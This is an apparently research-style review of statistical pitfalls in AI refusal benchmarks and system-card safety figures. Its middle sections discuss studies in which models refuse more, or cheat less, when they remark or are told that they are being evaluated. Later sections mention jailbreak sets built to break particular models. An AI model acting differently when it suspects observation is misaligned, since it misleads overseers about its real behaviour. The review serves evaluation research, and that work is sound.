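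These methods may miss an important kind of error in refusal sets. Suppose a harmless request is mislabeled as harmful, so refusing it counts as correct. Stricter models also refuse more harmless requests, so they will tend to get this prompt "right". The prompt will then correlate positively with the others, and the methods won't flag it.

Such errors do occur. MultiJail is supposed to contain only harmful requests, but when Zhang, Patel and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate the 315 English prompts, it rated 45 of them harmless or mostly harmless. One was about preventing criminals from using the writer's credit card details. The researchers found other errors by comparing translations of the same prompt. In Bengali, a request to hot-wire a car had become a request to warm one up, and models answered it far more often than the difficulty of the English version predicted. IRT flagged the prompt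 as unusual, but it took a Bengali speaker to identify the mistranslation.

### Prompts that every model refuses

If every model refuses a prompt, the prompt adds nothing to a ranking of those models, but it may still belong in a safety test. Developers want to know whether the next model will still refuse to help with the most dangerous tasks, and a test containing only prompts that divide current models may include no requests of this kind. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues themselves warn that reproducing a benchmark's scores with fewer prompts does not show that the benchmark predicts safety in use.

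Easy prompts can also reveal odd behaviour. Person-fit statistics measure how well a model's pattern of replies matches its estimated θ. A model that refuses difficult prompts but answers ones that nearly every other model refuses fits poorly, even if its overall score looks normal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models to be as cautious as possible on only some prompts, and a person-fit test detected 80% to 100% of these cases in each version of the experiment. It also flagged 10% of models that had no such instruction. The method needs both easy and difficult prompts, so keeping only the most informative prompts would weaken it.

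The set of informative prompts also changes over time. A prompt with a = 2 and b = 0 gives 1.0 units of information about an average model. If the next generation of models is two standard deviations stricter, it will refuse this prompt 98% of the time, and the information will fall to 0.07. With 25 such prompts, the standard error of θ would rise from 0.2 to 0.75. Spagliardi and colleagues stress that a prompt's a and b depend on which models are in the study.

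Evaluators who reuse a short test therefore need to recalibrate it regularly on new models. They can set a quota for each category of harm, fill it with informative prompts, and add a random sample of prompts that all current models refuse. These added prompts will do little to rank the models, but they can show when a model no longer refuses them. For a one-off evaluation, Spagliardi and colleagues suggest that running the full benchmark may be better than calibrating an IRT model.

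### IRT with repeated rollouts

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used one greedy reply per prompt. Greedy decoding tends to round refusal probabilities to 0% or 100%, which can distort the item parameters. If strict models refuse a prompt 95% of the time and lenient models refuse it 55% of the time, a study may discard the prompt because both figures round to 100%. If the figures are 55% and 45%, they round to 100% and 0%, and the study may greatly overestimate the prompt's discrimination.

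Using one sampled reply avoids this rounding, because the 2PL already treats each label as a random draw, but makes the estimates less precise. Greedy replies also varied between collections. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected them again from the same hosted models, the labels changed on a median of 2.8% of prompts in Do-Not-Answer, a set of harmful requests. The median was 25% on TruthfulQA, where a small change in wording can push a reply across the judge's threshold.

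Zhang, Patel and colleagues simulated the effect of sampling noise on data in which a single trait determined every refusal probability. With one reply per prompt, the leading dimension accounted for 24% of the variance. With ten replies it accounted for 73%, and with thirty for more than 85%. A weak leading dimension in single-reply data is therefore weak evidence that several traits determine refusal. Stewart and colleagues' result is harder to explain this way, because extra traits that fitted only random noise would not improve predictions of hidden labels.

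IRT extends easily to repeated rollouts. With K independent rollouts of a prompt, the number of refusals is binomial with probability P, and the information becomes Ka²P(1 − P). *CWE-bench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents handle software security tasks, used the Rasch version with four attempts at each of 250 tasks. The estimated abilities ranked the agents in the same order as their success rates, because every agent attempted every task equally often. IRT also placed agents and tasks on a common scale, on which 66 tasks were too hard for even the best agent to solve half the time.

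Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, extended the 2PL to accept counts from repeated trials and the probabilities that a model assigns to the options of a multiple-choice question. In their simulations, the errors in a and b fell in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of models. Running each model more often reduces the noise in its results but can't make up for having few models, because repeated trials don't add independent test-takers.

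They also compared the two kinds of data on a knowledge test, using 22 models that had both. Replacing each probability with the model's top choice raised the average score, which seems to explain much of the gap in estimated ability between the two. Greedy decoding can raise a refusal rate in the same way.

More detailed data do not always improve the fit. *The Masked Advantage* (2026), a study of cultural knowledge in different languages, found that right-or-wrong labels predicted held-out replies better than option probabilities did. The paper attributes this to noise and poor calibration in the probabilities. That explanation doesn't apply to refusal counts, which come from complete replies rather than the probability of one token.

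The binomial version assumes that all models with the same θ have the same refusal probability on a given prompt. But a model may be unusually strict about one request, and all ten rollouts of that prompt will reflect this. Ten rollouts of one prompt therefore give less information about θ than single rollouts of ten similar prompts, although the formula counts them as equal. Takayama and Shimizu allow for this by treating all of a model's results on one item as a cluster when they calculate the standard error of its ability.

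For refusals, the largest dataset of this kind comes from Zhang, Patel and colleagues. They drew ten replies to each of 3,150 prompts (315 requests in ten languages) from each of 61 configurations, about 1.9 million replies. The configurations were 16 models at up to four sampling settings each, so there were far fewer than 61 independent test-takers. Two settings of the same model differed in θ by 0.04 on average, compared with 0.47 for different models with similar overall failure rates.

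They handled extreme prompts sensibly. To put the ten languages on one scale, they needed reference prompts that behaved alike in all of them, and they chose 40 from those that got a safe reply between 5% and 95% of the time. Prompts outside that range would have added little information about the scale. They still kept all 315 requests in the main analysis, so the filter affected the calibration but not the range of harms the study covered.

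Data like these could also show how often prompts whose results vary across one model's rollouts also separate different models. Nobody seems to have tested this for refusals, so an evaluator cannot yet assume that either kind of variation is a good substitute for the other.

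## How did prompt choice affect studies of evaluation awareness and refusal?

In the intermediate steps they write before answering, reasoning models sometimes remark that a request may be a test. Researchers call this verbalized evaluation awareness. If such remarks lead a model to refuse more, tests will overstate how often it refuses harmful requests in ordinary use. Studies from 2026 disagree about whether the remarks increase refusal. The studies used very different prompts, numbers of rollouts and estimands, which could explain part of the disagreement.

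In May 2026 Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, published *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*, a joint study with the UK AI Security Institute by Aranguri and Bloom. They found that roughly 3% to 6% of rollouts mentioned a possible test, and that these rollouts refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often than the rest. They also concluded that mentioning a possible test itself made Kimi K2.5 refuse more on FORTRESS, a benchmark that includes harmful requests in the style of attacks.

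Three days later, Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour*. They tested eight open models on safety, alignment, moral dilemmas and political opinion. Answers in aware and unaware rollouts differed by at most 3.7 points.

Two other studies used narrower sets of prompts. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Aranguri and Zhuang used the FORTRESS prompts that produced the most remarks about testing. In the independent draft report *Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models*, Jonnalagadda (2026) told models they were being evaluated and grouped the prompts by whether the models then remarked on it.

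| Study | Models | Prompts | Rollouts per prompt | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff | 8 open models | 500 in each of four benchmarks | 10 | Majority labels of aware and unaware rollouts |
| *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* | Qwen3 32B | 55 from FORTRESS with the most awareness | 500 | Refusal rates of aware and unaware rollouts |
| Jonnalagadda (main test) | Qwen3 235B | 125 safety prompts, then 200 others | 1 per instruction | Change in refusals where a remark appeared, minus the change where none did |

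### How much room the refusal rate has to rise

Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff point out that their models rarely behaved unsafely on the safety and alignment benchmarks, which contained no jailbreaks, so a remark about testing could not make them much safer. If a model already refuses 95% of requests, its refusal rate can rise by at most 5 percentage points. On the 55 FORTRESS prompts, Qwen3 32B refused in only 34.7% of unaware rollouts, so its rate could rise by about 65 points.

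The same shift in log odds can therefore look large in one study and small in another. Averaged over prompts, Qwen3 32B refused 38.8% of the time in unaware rollouts and 73.6% of the time when it remarked that the user was testing its safety, a 4.4-fold increase in the odds of refusal. The same increase in odds would raise a refusal rate of 95% to 98.8%, or by 3.8 points. The 95% is assumed, so the similarity to the 3.7 points that Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found is a coincidence. Still, their result does not rule out a large effect on borderline prompts.

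Their average also covers eight models, so an effect confined to one model would appear at an eighth of its size. When they inserted remarks into the models' reasoning, most of the effect on the safety benchmark came from Qwen3 32B, the model in the 55-prompt study.

### What ten rollouts can show

To compare aware and unaware rollouts of the same prompt, a researcher needs at least one of each. If a model mentions testing in 5% of its rollouts of a prompt, ten rollouts have a 40% chance of including both kinds. If the rate is 1%, the chance is 10%. With 500 rollouts, the chance is above 99% at either rate. A comparison based on ten rollouts per prompt therefore consists mostly of prompts that often lead the model to mention testing, even if nobody filtered the prompts.

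Small groups can also distort comparisons of majority labels. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff compared the majority label of each prompt's aware rollouts with that of its unaware rollouts. Suppose a prompt has a 90% refusal probability whether or not the model mentions testing, and one of its ten rollouts is aware. The majority of the nine unaware rollouts will be refusals 99.9% of the time, but the single aware rollout will be a refusal only 90% of the time. Over many such prompts, remarks about testing would appear to lower the refusal rate by about 10 points even though they have no effect.

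The error is reversed for prompts that the model usually answers. With a refusal probability of 40%, the majority of nine is a refusal 27% of the time, so the aware rollouts would appear to refuse 13 points more. Since the models mostly behaved safely, the first kind of error was probably more common on the safety benchmark and would have hidden part of any real increase. Comparing refusal fractions instead of majority labels avoids both errors.

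### Pooled and per-prompt averages

*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* used 500 rollouts per prompt, so it could measure the refusal rates of aware and unaware rollouts much more precisely. It also separated remarks in which the model suspects that the user is testing what it can do, such as following complicated instructions, from those in which it suspects a test of whether it will refuse. A language model sorted the rollouts, and its labels mostly agreed with blind hand-grading of small samples.

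| Rollouts | Pooled refusal rate | Average of per-prompt rates | Prompts in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remark about testing | 34.7% | 38.8% | 55 |
| Remark about testing capabilities | 42.6% | 48.7% | 50 |
| Remark about testing safety | 79.8% | 73.6% | 49 |

The gap in refusal rate between safety-aware and unaware rollouts is 45 points when all rollouts count equally and 35 points when all prompts count equally. The 45-point figure gives more weight to prompts that often produce safety-aware rollouts, and these may be prompts the model would refuse anyway.

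A made-up example shows how much pooling rollouts across prompts can mislead. Suppose a model refuses prompt L 90% of the time and prompt M 20% of the time, whether or not it remarks about testing. It makes such remarks in 40% of its rollouts of L and 5% of its rollouts of M. With 500 rollouts of each prompt, 225 rollouts contain such remarks, 200 of them from L, and their pooled refusal rate is 82%. The pooled rate for the other 775 rollouts is 47%. The pooled rates differ by 35 points, although the remarks make no difference on either prompt.

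Averaging by prompt removes this error only if both averages cover the same prompts. If M never produced a remark, the aware average would be 90%, from L alone, and the unaware average would be 55%, from both prompts, again giving a false gap of 35 points. The 35-point gap in the real data has this weakness, because six of the 55 prompts had no safety-aware rollouts.

The published averages limit how much those six prompts can affect the gap. If the model always answered them in unaware rollouts, its average refusal rate in unaware rollouts of the other 49 prompts would be 43.6%. If it always refused them, that average would be 31.3%. The average gap on the 49 prompts with both kinds of rollout is therefore between 30 and 42 points. Differences between prompts account for part of the pooled 45-point gap, but most of it remains when aware and unaware rollouts of the same prompt are compared.

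Pooling also makes the result look too precise. The 95% interval for the pooled 79.8% extends only 1.4 points either way because it was calculated as if the 3,008 rollouts from 49 prompts were independent. The study also averages per-prompt compliance rates in safety-aware rollouts, and the interval for that average, 16.9% to 35.0%, is more than six times as wide.

A test overstates the refusal rate by the gap between aware and unaware rollouts multiplied by the share of aware rollouts, assuming that remarks about testing cause the whole gap. On the 55 prompts, a third of rollouts mentioned testing in some way and refused about 27 points more often than the unaware ones, so the overall rate would be about 9 points too high. In Aranguri and Bloom's study, the largest combination of share and gap, 6% of rollouts and 18 points, would add only about 1 point. Choosing the prompts with the most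 awareness makes the mechanism easier to study but greatly exaggerates its effect on a typical benchmark score.

### A result that did not replicate

Jonnalagadda sent each prompt once with a neutral instruction and once with a note saying that this was an evaluation and that safety researchers would review it and compare it with behaviour in deployment. The analysis then separated prompts for which a remark about testing appeared only with the note from those for which no remark appeared either time. If remarks cause refusals, adding the note should raise the refusal rate more in the first group.

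In the first run with Qwen3 235B, it rose 22.2 points more. Jonnalagadda then wrote down the analysis in advance and repeated it on new prompts from the same source, a set of safety questions called BeaverTails. This time the difference was −1.7 points. The changes within the first group follow by addition from the other published figures:

| | First run | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts where a remark appeared | 63 | 100 |
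| Change in their refusal rate | +23.8 points | +20.0 points |
| Prompts with no remark either time | 62 | 92 |
| Change in their refusal rate | +1.6 points | +21.7 points |
| Difference between the changes | +22.2 points | −1.7 points |
| 95% interval for the difference | 1.4 to 42.9 | −17.5 to 13.9 |

The result disappeared because the comparison group changed much more in the replication than in the first run. Refusals on the 63 selected prompts rose by about the same amount both times, which argues against regression to the mean, an obvious possible explanation when prompts are selected. In the first run, the comparison group's change had a 95% interval from −12.9 to 16.1 points, so 62 prompts with one rollout per instruction were too few to provide a reliable baseline.

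The choice of which result to follow up may have mattered more. Jonnalagadda had run the same analysis on several models and types of task, and followed up a striking positive result, which was likely to shrink on a second attempt. The result also depended on what counted as a remark, since the same data showed no clear effect under the first definition. The effect appeared after Jonnalagadda compared the judge's labels with 166 human labels and replaced one category of remark with a more accurate one. The change was well justified, but trying a second definition added another chance of getting a positive result by luck.

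The replication is weaker evidence against an effect than it appears from the two results. Their intervals imply standard errors of about 10.6 and 8.0 points, so the 24-point difference between them has a standard error of 13 (p = 0.07). The replication's minimum detectable effect was about 22 points, roughly the size of the original result. The replication rules out a very large effect but could easily have missed one of 10 points.

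More rollouts would also have made the grouping more reliable. With the evaluation note, Qwen3 235B mentioned testing in about 53% of its replies to the new prompts. A single rollout can't show whether a prompt produces such a remark half the time or every time, so each prompt's group depended partly on chance. The remark and the refusal also came from the same rollout, and, as Jonnalagadda acknowledges, an early inclination to refuse could have caused both. With twenty rollouts per instruction, the analysis could have compared aware and unaware replies to the same prompt under the same note. This would have ruled out differences between prompts as an explanation, but not an early inclination to refuse.

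### One note on three sets of prompts

Jonnalagadda also measured how the evaluation note changed refusals on other prompts, regardless of whether a remark appeared. Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compiled these prompts and labelled each one as written for an evaluation or taken from real use. The table gives the change in refusal rate, in percentage points.

| Prompts | Qwen3 235B | Claude Opus 4.7 |
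|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, no remark either time | +21.7 | −33.9 |
| Apollo collection, alignment tests only | +5.4 | −6.7 |
| Apollo collection, mixed set of 200 | +0.5 | 0.0 |

The note made Qwen refuse more and Opus refuse less on safety and alignment prompts, but the effect vanished in the mixed set. Many of the mixed prompts were ordinary tests of ability, which models hardly ever refuse. Opposite changes also cancelled out. Within the mixed set, Qwen's refusals rose by 5.7 points on alignment tests and fell by 6.4 points on tests of ability. (The rise on alignment tests was not statistically significant in that small sample, but a later and larger one confirmed it.)

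Prompt choice does not fully explain these results. In a separate experiment with the same note and 125 BeaverTails prompts, Opus's refusal rate did not change (95% interval roughly −10 to +13 points). The 33.9-point drop comes from 65 of the 75 safety prompts in its run. Refusals on the other ten fell by about 40 points, so excluding them cannot have produced the drop. Different model settings might explain the discrepancy, but until someone finds the cause, the 33.9-point drop is weak evidence about Opus.

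The six models that Jonnalagadda tested on the mixed set also refused evaluation prompts 7.5 to 13 points more often than prompts from real use, with or without the note. This difference may not come from models recognizing tests, because the two kinds of prompt also differ in topic and format, and an evaluation set that includes alignment tests is likely to contain more requests that a model would refuse in any setting. Jonnalagadda therefore describes the result as an association. Writing the same request in both styles would allow a stronger test.

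### Sorting prompts instead of dropping them

Grouping prompts by how often a model refuses them is a useful alternative to filtering. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) did this in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, which investigated why models answer dangerous questions in multiple-choice form but refuse them as open questions. They used the 3,668 questions of WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They asked Llama 3.1 8B the open version of each question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, and sorted the questions into those it never refused, refused one to five times, and refused six to ten times.

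Llama refused almost no questions in multiple-choice form, even those it had refused most often. It chose the right answer about equally often in all three groups, so the questions it refused were not simply the ones it couldn't answer. A filter that kept only variable prompts would have removed the questions with no refusals and those with ten, which provide the clearest comparison. Sorting the questions by refusal count did not bias the multiple-choice results, because those came from separate replies.

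Like the variable and invariant prompts discussed earlier, these groups depend on the number of rollouts. Qwen3 8B refused so rarely that Epifantsev and colleagues used only two groups for it, refused and never refused, based on eight runs. The two models' "never refused" groups are therefore not quite comparable.

Studies of evaluation awareness could use the same approach. With 500 rollouts per prompt, a researcher could use half of the unaware rollouts to sort prompts by refusal rate and the other half as the baseline for the aware ones. Reporting the effect in each group would let readers estimate the effect on another benchmark. If remarks about testing raised refusal rates by 30 percentage points on borderline prompts and by 2 points on all others, a benchmark with 80% borderline prompts would show an effect of 24.4 points, and one with 10% would show 4.8. Two studies with those results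 would seem to contradict each other even though the model behaved the same way in both.

### Different models and different interventions

The studies might disagree even on the same prompts because they changed different things. Aranguri and Bloom took a rollout whose reasoning included a remark about testing, sampled new continuations from just before and just after the remark, and compared the refusal rates. Both sets share the same prompt and earlier reasoning, so the comparison isolates the effect of a remark in a place where the model actually made one.

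The method works poorly if the model makes the remark again. When *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* tried it on Qwen3 32B, 66% of the continuations started before the remark expressed the same kind of suspicion, so if a remark raised refusals by 30 points wherever it appeared, the comparison would show an increase of only about 10. The test also used only 44 of the 55 prompts, because it needed at least five rollouts with each kind of remark.

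Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff resampled until the reasoning contained no remark about testing, and they often reached their limit of 20 attempts. This ensures that the continuations differ in whether they contain such a remark, but those without one may differ in other ways too. In samples where the model happens to find the request less suspicious, it may be both less likely to mention testing and more likely to comply.

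In their other main experiment, they inserted a remark into reasoning that had none. This measures how a model responds to a suspicion it had not expressed itself, which may differ from the effect of its own remarks. On political questions, a remark inserted at the very start of the reasoning raised the share of noncommittal answers by 11.3 points. A remark inserted about a third of the way through had almost no effect, perhaps because the models had largely settled on an answer by then.

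Remarks and refusals could also share a cause inside the model. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found that altering QwQ 32B's internal activity reduced both, but that the loss of the remarks explained only 4% to 10% of the fall in refusals (*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*). If other models work similarly, aware rollouts can have a much higher refusal rate even when deleting the remark changes little. The large gap on the 55 prompts and the small effects of inserting or removing text would then both be correct.

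A model's belief about what a test is for may matter more than its suspicion that it is being tested. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how OpenAI's agents respond to warnings and restrictions during long tasks. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its success rate. Telling it what the evaluation was testing shifted the rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. These were not refusal tests, but the pattern is consistent with the large difference in refusals between capability-aware and safety-aware rollouts.

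The response can also change between versions of a model. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small, tentative experiment, on cheating rather than refusal, that added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.1's cheating rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%, while Claude Fable 5.2's fell from 34% to 7%. Both models received the same task and the same added line, so prompt selection cannot explain the difference.

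## What do published safety evaluations do?

Developers publish refusal rates in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Academic groups publish them with benchmarks, and government institutes publish them in reports on particular models. Few of these documents give every setting a reader needs to judge how precise the rates are.

The table compares eight recent evaluations. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on requests about weapons, terrorism and crime, and Inspect Evals has a version that anyone can rerun. The developers' entries come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and its earlier card for Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* model card. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested models as research assistants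 inside a simulated AI company. "Not stated" means the source does not give the detail alongside the result.

| Evaluation | Prompts | Rollouts per prompt | Temperature | Judge | Error bars and what they cover | Filter on prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS (Knight and colleagues) | 500 adversarial, 500 benign | Not stated | 0.7, or 1.0 for reasoning models | Three-model panel; GPT-4o-mini for over-refusal | Not stated | Written to get past particular developers' models |
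| FORTRESS rerun (Inspect Evals) | 132 of each kind | 1 | 0.7 | Same | One standard error, for similar prompts | Same prompts, one subject |
| Harmful requests, Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | ± figures, coverage not stated | Not stated |
| Misuse of Claude Code, Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 61 malicious, 61 permitted | 10 | Not stated | Not stated | None | Not stated |
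| Fixed jailbreaks, Astra (OpenAI) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 95% intervals, coverage not stated | Attacks generated to break earlier GPT models |
| Biology requests, Astra (OpenAI) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | None | Not stated |
| Text safety, Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google DeepMind) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Automated, model not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
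| Research assistance (Souly and colleagues) | Not stated | Varies | Not stated | Language model, some human review | Not stated | Drew on earlier behaviour of two tested models |

### The older benchmarks

StrongREJECT, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench are sets of harmful requests, and AILuminate is a larger collection from MLCommons, an industry consortium. These four benchmarks, along with XSTest, OR-Bench and the HELM Safety leaderboard, date from 2023 and 2024. They are not in the table because the teams that use them now mostly choose their own settings. For example, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues drew one greedy reply to each HarmBench prompt, while Larsen drew twenty replies at four temperatures.

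The choice of judge varies just as much. Beyer and colleagues list studies that use HarmBench's classifier, StrongREJECT's classifier, a general model with custom instructions or a newly trained judge, and some that don't name their judge. HarmBench came with standard attack code, but many researchers write their own. To see how much such details matter, Beyer and colleagues ran one automated attack on Llama 3.1 8B under several reasonable setups. The attack succeeded on 71% to 85% of prompts when the model had a system prompt and on 47% when it had none.

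Beyer and colleagues consider XSTest's prompts clear but too few. They say OR-Bench has more prompts, but that many are ambiguous because a language model wrote them. They prefer StrongREJECT's approach of comparing several developers' usage rules before collecting any prompts.

### Benchmarks built from failures

As models improve, they refuse nearly everything in an ordinary set of harmful requests, so evaluators look for prompts that some model has already failed. OpenAI introduced its Production Benchmarks after its earlier tests became saturated, and built them around conversations its existing models handled badly. OR-Bench's hard subset consists of about 1,000 harmless-looking requests that several large models had refused.

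Selecting attacks that succeeded against particular models puts those models at a disadvantage, as does filtering on one model's variable prompts. Suppose an old and a new model each fail on 100 of 1,000 attacks, and 50 of the failures are shared. An evaluator who keeps only the 100 attacks that succeeded against the old model will record a refusal rate of 0% for the old model and 50% for the new one, although the two are equally robust.

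OpenAI acknowledges the problem in its test of fixed jailbreaks. The attacks came from other models that were instructed to break past GPT models, so OpenAI describes the lower scores of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as expected. Half of the attacks came from a model that was not used in Astra's training. This checks whether Astra has only learned to resist familiar attackers, but it doesn't remove the disadvantage to the older models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cybersecurity jailbreak tests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If OpenAI selected those attacks in the same way, part of the 32.5-point gap comes from the selection.

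Knight and colleagues tried to spread the disadvantage evenly across developers. Their testers probed several models in March and April 2025 and then wrote the FORTRESS attacks. About a fifth of the prompts targeted each of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and the last fifth targeted other developers. As a check, they tested five open-weight models that had not been used in writing the attacks, found a similar pattern of scores, and concluded that the bias was minimal. This check is weak because two of the five models came from Meta, one of the targeted developers, and nobody knows how any of the five would have scored on attacks written without a target.

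### What the ± means on FORTRESS

For each FORTRESS attack, experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether a reply gives dangerous help. Three judge models answer each question, and the majority answer counts. The tested model's risk score is the share of questions answered "yes", averaged over the attacks. For the benign prompts, FORTRESS reports the over-refusal rate, which is the share of prompts the model refuses.

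Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source evaluation software, runs each prompt once by default. If the evaluator requests repeated runs, called epochs in Inspect, the software normally averages each prompt's scores and calculates the standard error from those averages. This is the right method for drawing conclusions about similar prompts. If the prompts themselves are related, the evaluator has to request clustered standard errors.

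Inspect Evals, a collection of tests for Inspect, gives an over-refusal rate of 2.3 ± 1.3% for GPT-4.1 mini on 132 benign prompts about political violence and terrorism. The 1.3 is one standard error, not a 95% interval, since 2.3% is three refusals out of 132 and √(0.023 × 0.977 / 132) is 0.013. Knight and colleagues had measured 0.76% for the same model, or one refusal, so the two results differ by two refusals. Separate runs on three subtopics each gave 0.0 ± 0.0, but one of those subtopics has only nine prompts, so its true rate could be as high as 28% (the one-sided 95% upper bound).

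Scale AI's *Fortress* leaderboard also gives ± figures, such as a risk score of 12.96 ± 2.34 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With that average, the standard error over 500 prompts is at most 1.5 points, so this ± is probably a 95% interval. If so, the two sources use the same symbol for different widths. The leaderboard gives no margins for over-refusal, where scores range from 0.49% to 21.07%.

For all 13 models whose risk scores appear in the paper's text or tables, the leaderboard's scores are also 1 to 5 points lower. Random error would have moved some of them up. The likely cause is a change of prompts, because 21.07% of 500 prompts would be 105.35 refusals, which is not a whole number, whereas 213 refusals out of 1,011 prompts is 21.07%. Scale AI says that the leaderboard uses private prompts as well as the public 500, but according to a caption on the same page, the scores use only the public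 ones.

The judges also introduce error. Inspect Evals reports that they sometimes refuse to grade a reply, especially o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A judge's refusal counts as an abstention, a tie counts as harmful, and a reply that all three judges refuse to grade is excluded. Judges probably refuse most often when a reply is especially dangerous, so excluding these replies may make a model look safer. Knight and colleagues found 89% agreement between the panel and human graders. However, *Safer or Luckier?* found that judges who agree more with humans aren't necessarily less swayed by superficial features of a reply, so the panel could still be biased for or against particular models.

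### Anthropic's harmless response rate

Anthropic tests harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, and reports the share of prompts for which the reply did not facilitate the harm. This differs from a refusal rate because a model can refuse the explicit request and still give related practical detail, as Fable 5.1 sometimes did. In one case it declined to name an injection dose but explained how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's deliberately conservative grading flagged many such replies. Fable 5.1 scored lower than Opus 5, mostly because of its replies to requests about illegal drugs.

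| Setting | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| API, no system prompt | 94.67% ± 0.73 | 96.34% ± 0.16 |
| Claude.ai | 99.53% ± 0.08 | 98.54% ± 0.14 |

Anthropic does not say what the ± figures beside these results represent. The 1.67-point gap on the API is 2.2 standard errors if the figures are standard errors and 4.4 if they are 95% intervals, so it is likely to be real for these prompts either way. But the order of the models reverses on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, where a system prompt adds safety instructions. Which model looks safer therefore depends on the setting, however many rollouts are run.

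It is also unclear why Fable 5.1's margin on the API is more than four times as wide as Opus 5's. If both are 95% intervals from independent labels, they correspond to about 3,600 labels for Fable 5.1 and 53,000 for Opus 5. Anthropic pools results with and without thinking for models that offer both, which could account for a factor of two in the number of labels. The rest of the difference could come from a much smaller sample for Fable 5.1, or from a formula that allows for differences between prompts for one model but not the other.

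Results from different cards are not directly comparable. The July card gives Claude Fable 5 an over-refusal rate of 0.49% on Claude.ai, and the September card gives the same model 0.59%. Its over-refusal rate on child safety questions rose from 0.12% to 0.45%. Anthropic attributes such changes to routine updates to its tests, and it reruns older models so that results within each card are comparable.

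### Can the sample support the difference?

Anthropic's Claude Code test is one of the few in a system card that gives both n and K. Each model had a set of coding tools and received 61 malicious requests, such as writing malware, ten times each. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 92.37% and Claude Opus 5 refused 89.00%. Anthropic marks Sonnet 5's score as the best, with a note that the marking ignores the margin of error. (The percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of refusals out of 610, so some runs probably dropped out, but too few to matter here.)

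The 3.37-point gap equals about two prompts out of 61. Anthropic does not publish how the variation divides between prompts and rollouts. If it splits four to one, as in the running example, the two models' sampling variances add up to 0.034. For these 61 prompts alone, the standard error is √(0.034 / 610), or 0.7 points, and the gap is 4.5 times as large. Even if every prompt had the same refusal probability, which would maximize the sampling variance, the standard error would be 1.7 points and the gap would still be barely significant.

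Ten runs are enough to show that Sonnet 5 refuses more of these 61 requests than the other model does. Extending that result to malicious coding requests in general adds uncertainty, because refusal rates vary between prompts. If the two models' refusal probabilities have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error is 1.7 points and the gap falls just short of significance. If the correlation is 0.8, the standard error is 2.3 points and the gap is only 1.5 times the standard error. Anthropic would need roughly 130 to 220 prompts to detect a gap of this size for similar requests.

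Because of its extra refusals, Sonnet 5 also completed fewer of the 61 permitted requests than Opus 5 (91.55% compared with 99.82%, a difference of about five prompts). Anthropic's card for Sonnet 5 describes the same trade-off relative to the older Sonnet 4.6.

Detecting a larger gap takes much less data. On 112 harmful computer-use tasks, Opus 5 refused 93.75% and Opus 4.8 refused 81.70%, averaged over runs with and without thinking. These are 210 and 183 refusals out of 224, which suggests one run per task in each mode. Opus 5 therefore failed to refuse the equivalent of 7 tasks, and Opus 4.8 the equivalent of 20.5. If they never failed on the same task, which is the least favourable case for the comparison, McNemar's formula gives a z-score of (20.5 − 7) / √27.5, or 2.6. Any overlap between the failures would raise it. The 12-point improvement is well supported, even though Anthropic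 published no error bar for it.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI reports scores for its tests of biology requests without giving the number of prompts. The share of safe replies to the most dangerous requests rose from 94.3% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.8% with Astra. The share of harmless requests that the model did not over-refuse fell from 98.9% to 97.8%, which OpenAI calls a slight regression. With one rollout per prompt and no pairing, detecting the first change with 80% power would take about 145 prompts per model, and detecting the second would take about 2,100. A paired comparison would need fewer. Without the number of prompts, a reader can't tell whether the regression is more than noise.

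OpenAI ran those tests on the model alone. SecureBio, an outside group, tested Astra with its safeguards in place and counted both blocked requests and replies with no real substance as refusals. By that measure, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones, down from 99%. Over-refusal rose by 3.7 points in this test and by 1.1 points in OpenAI's. The two tests differed in prompts, scoring and safeguards, so the gap between their results has several possible causes.

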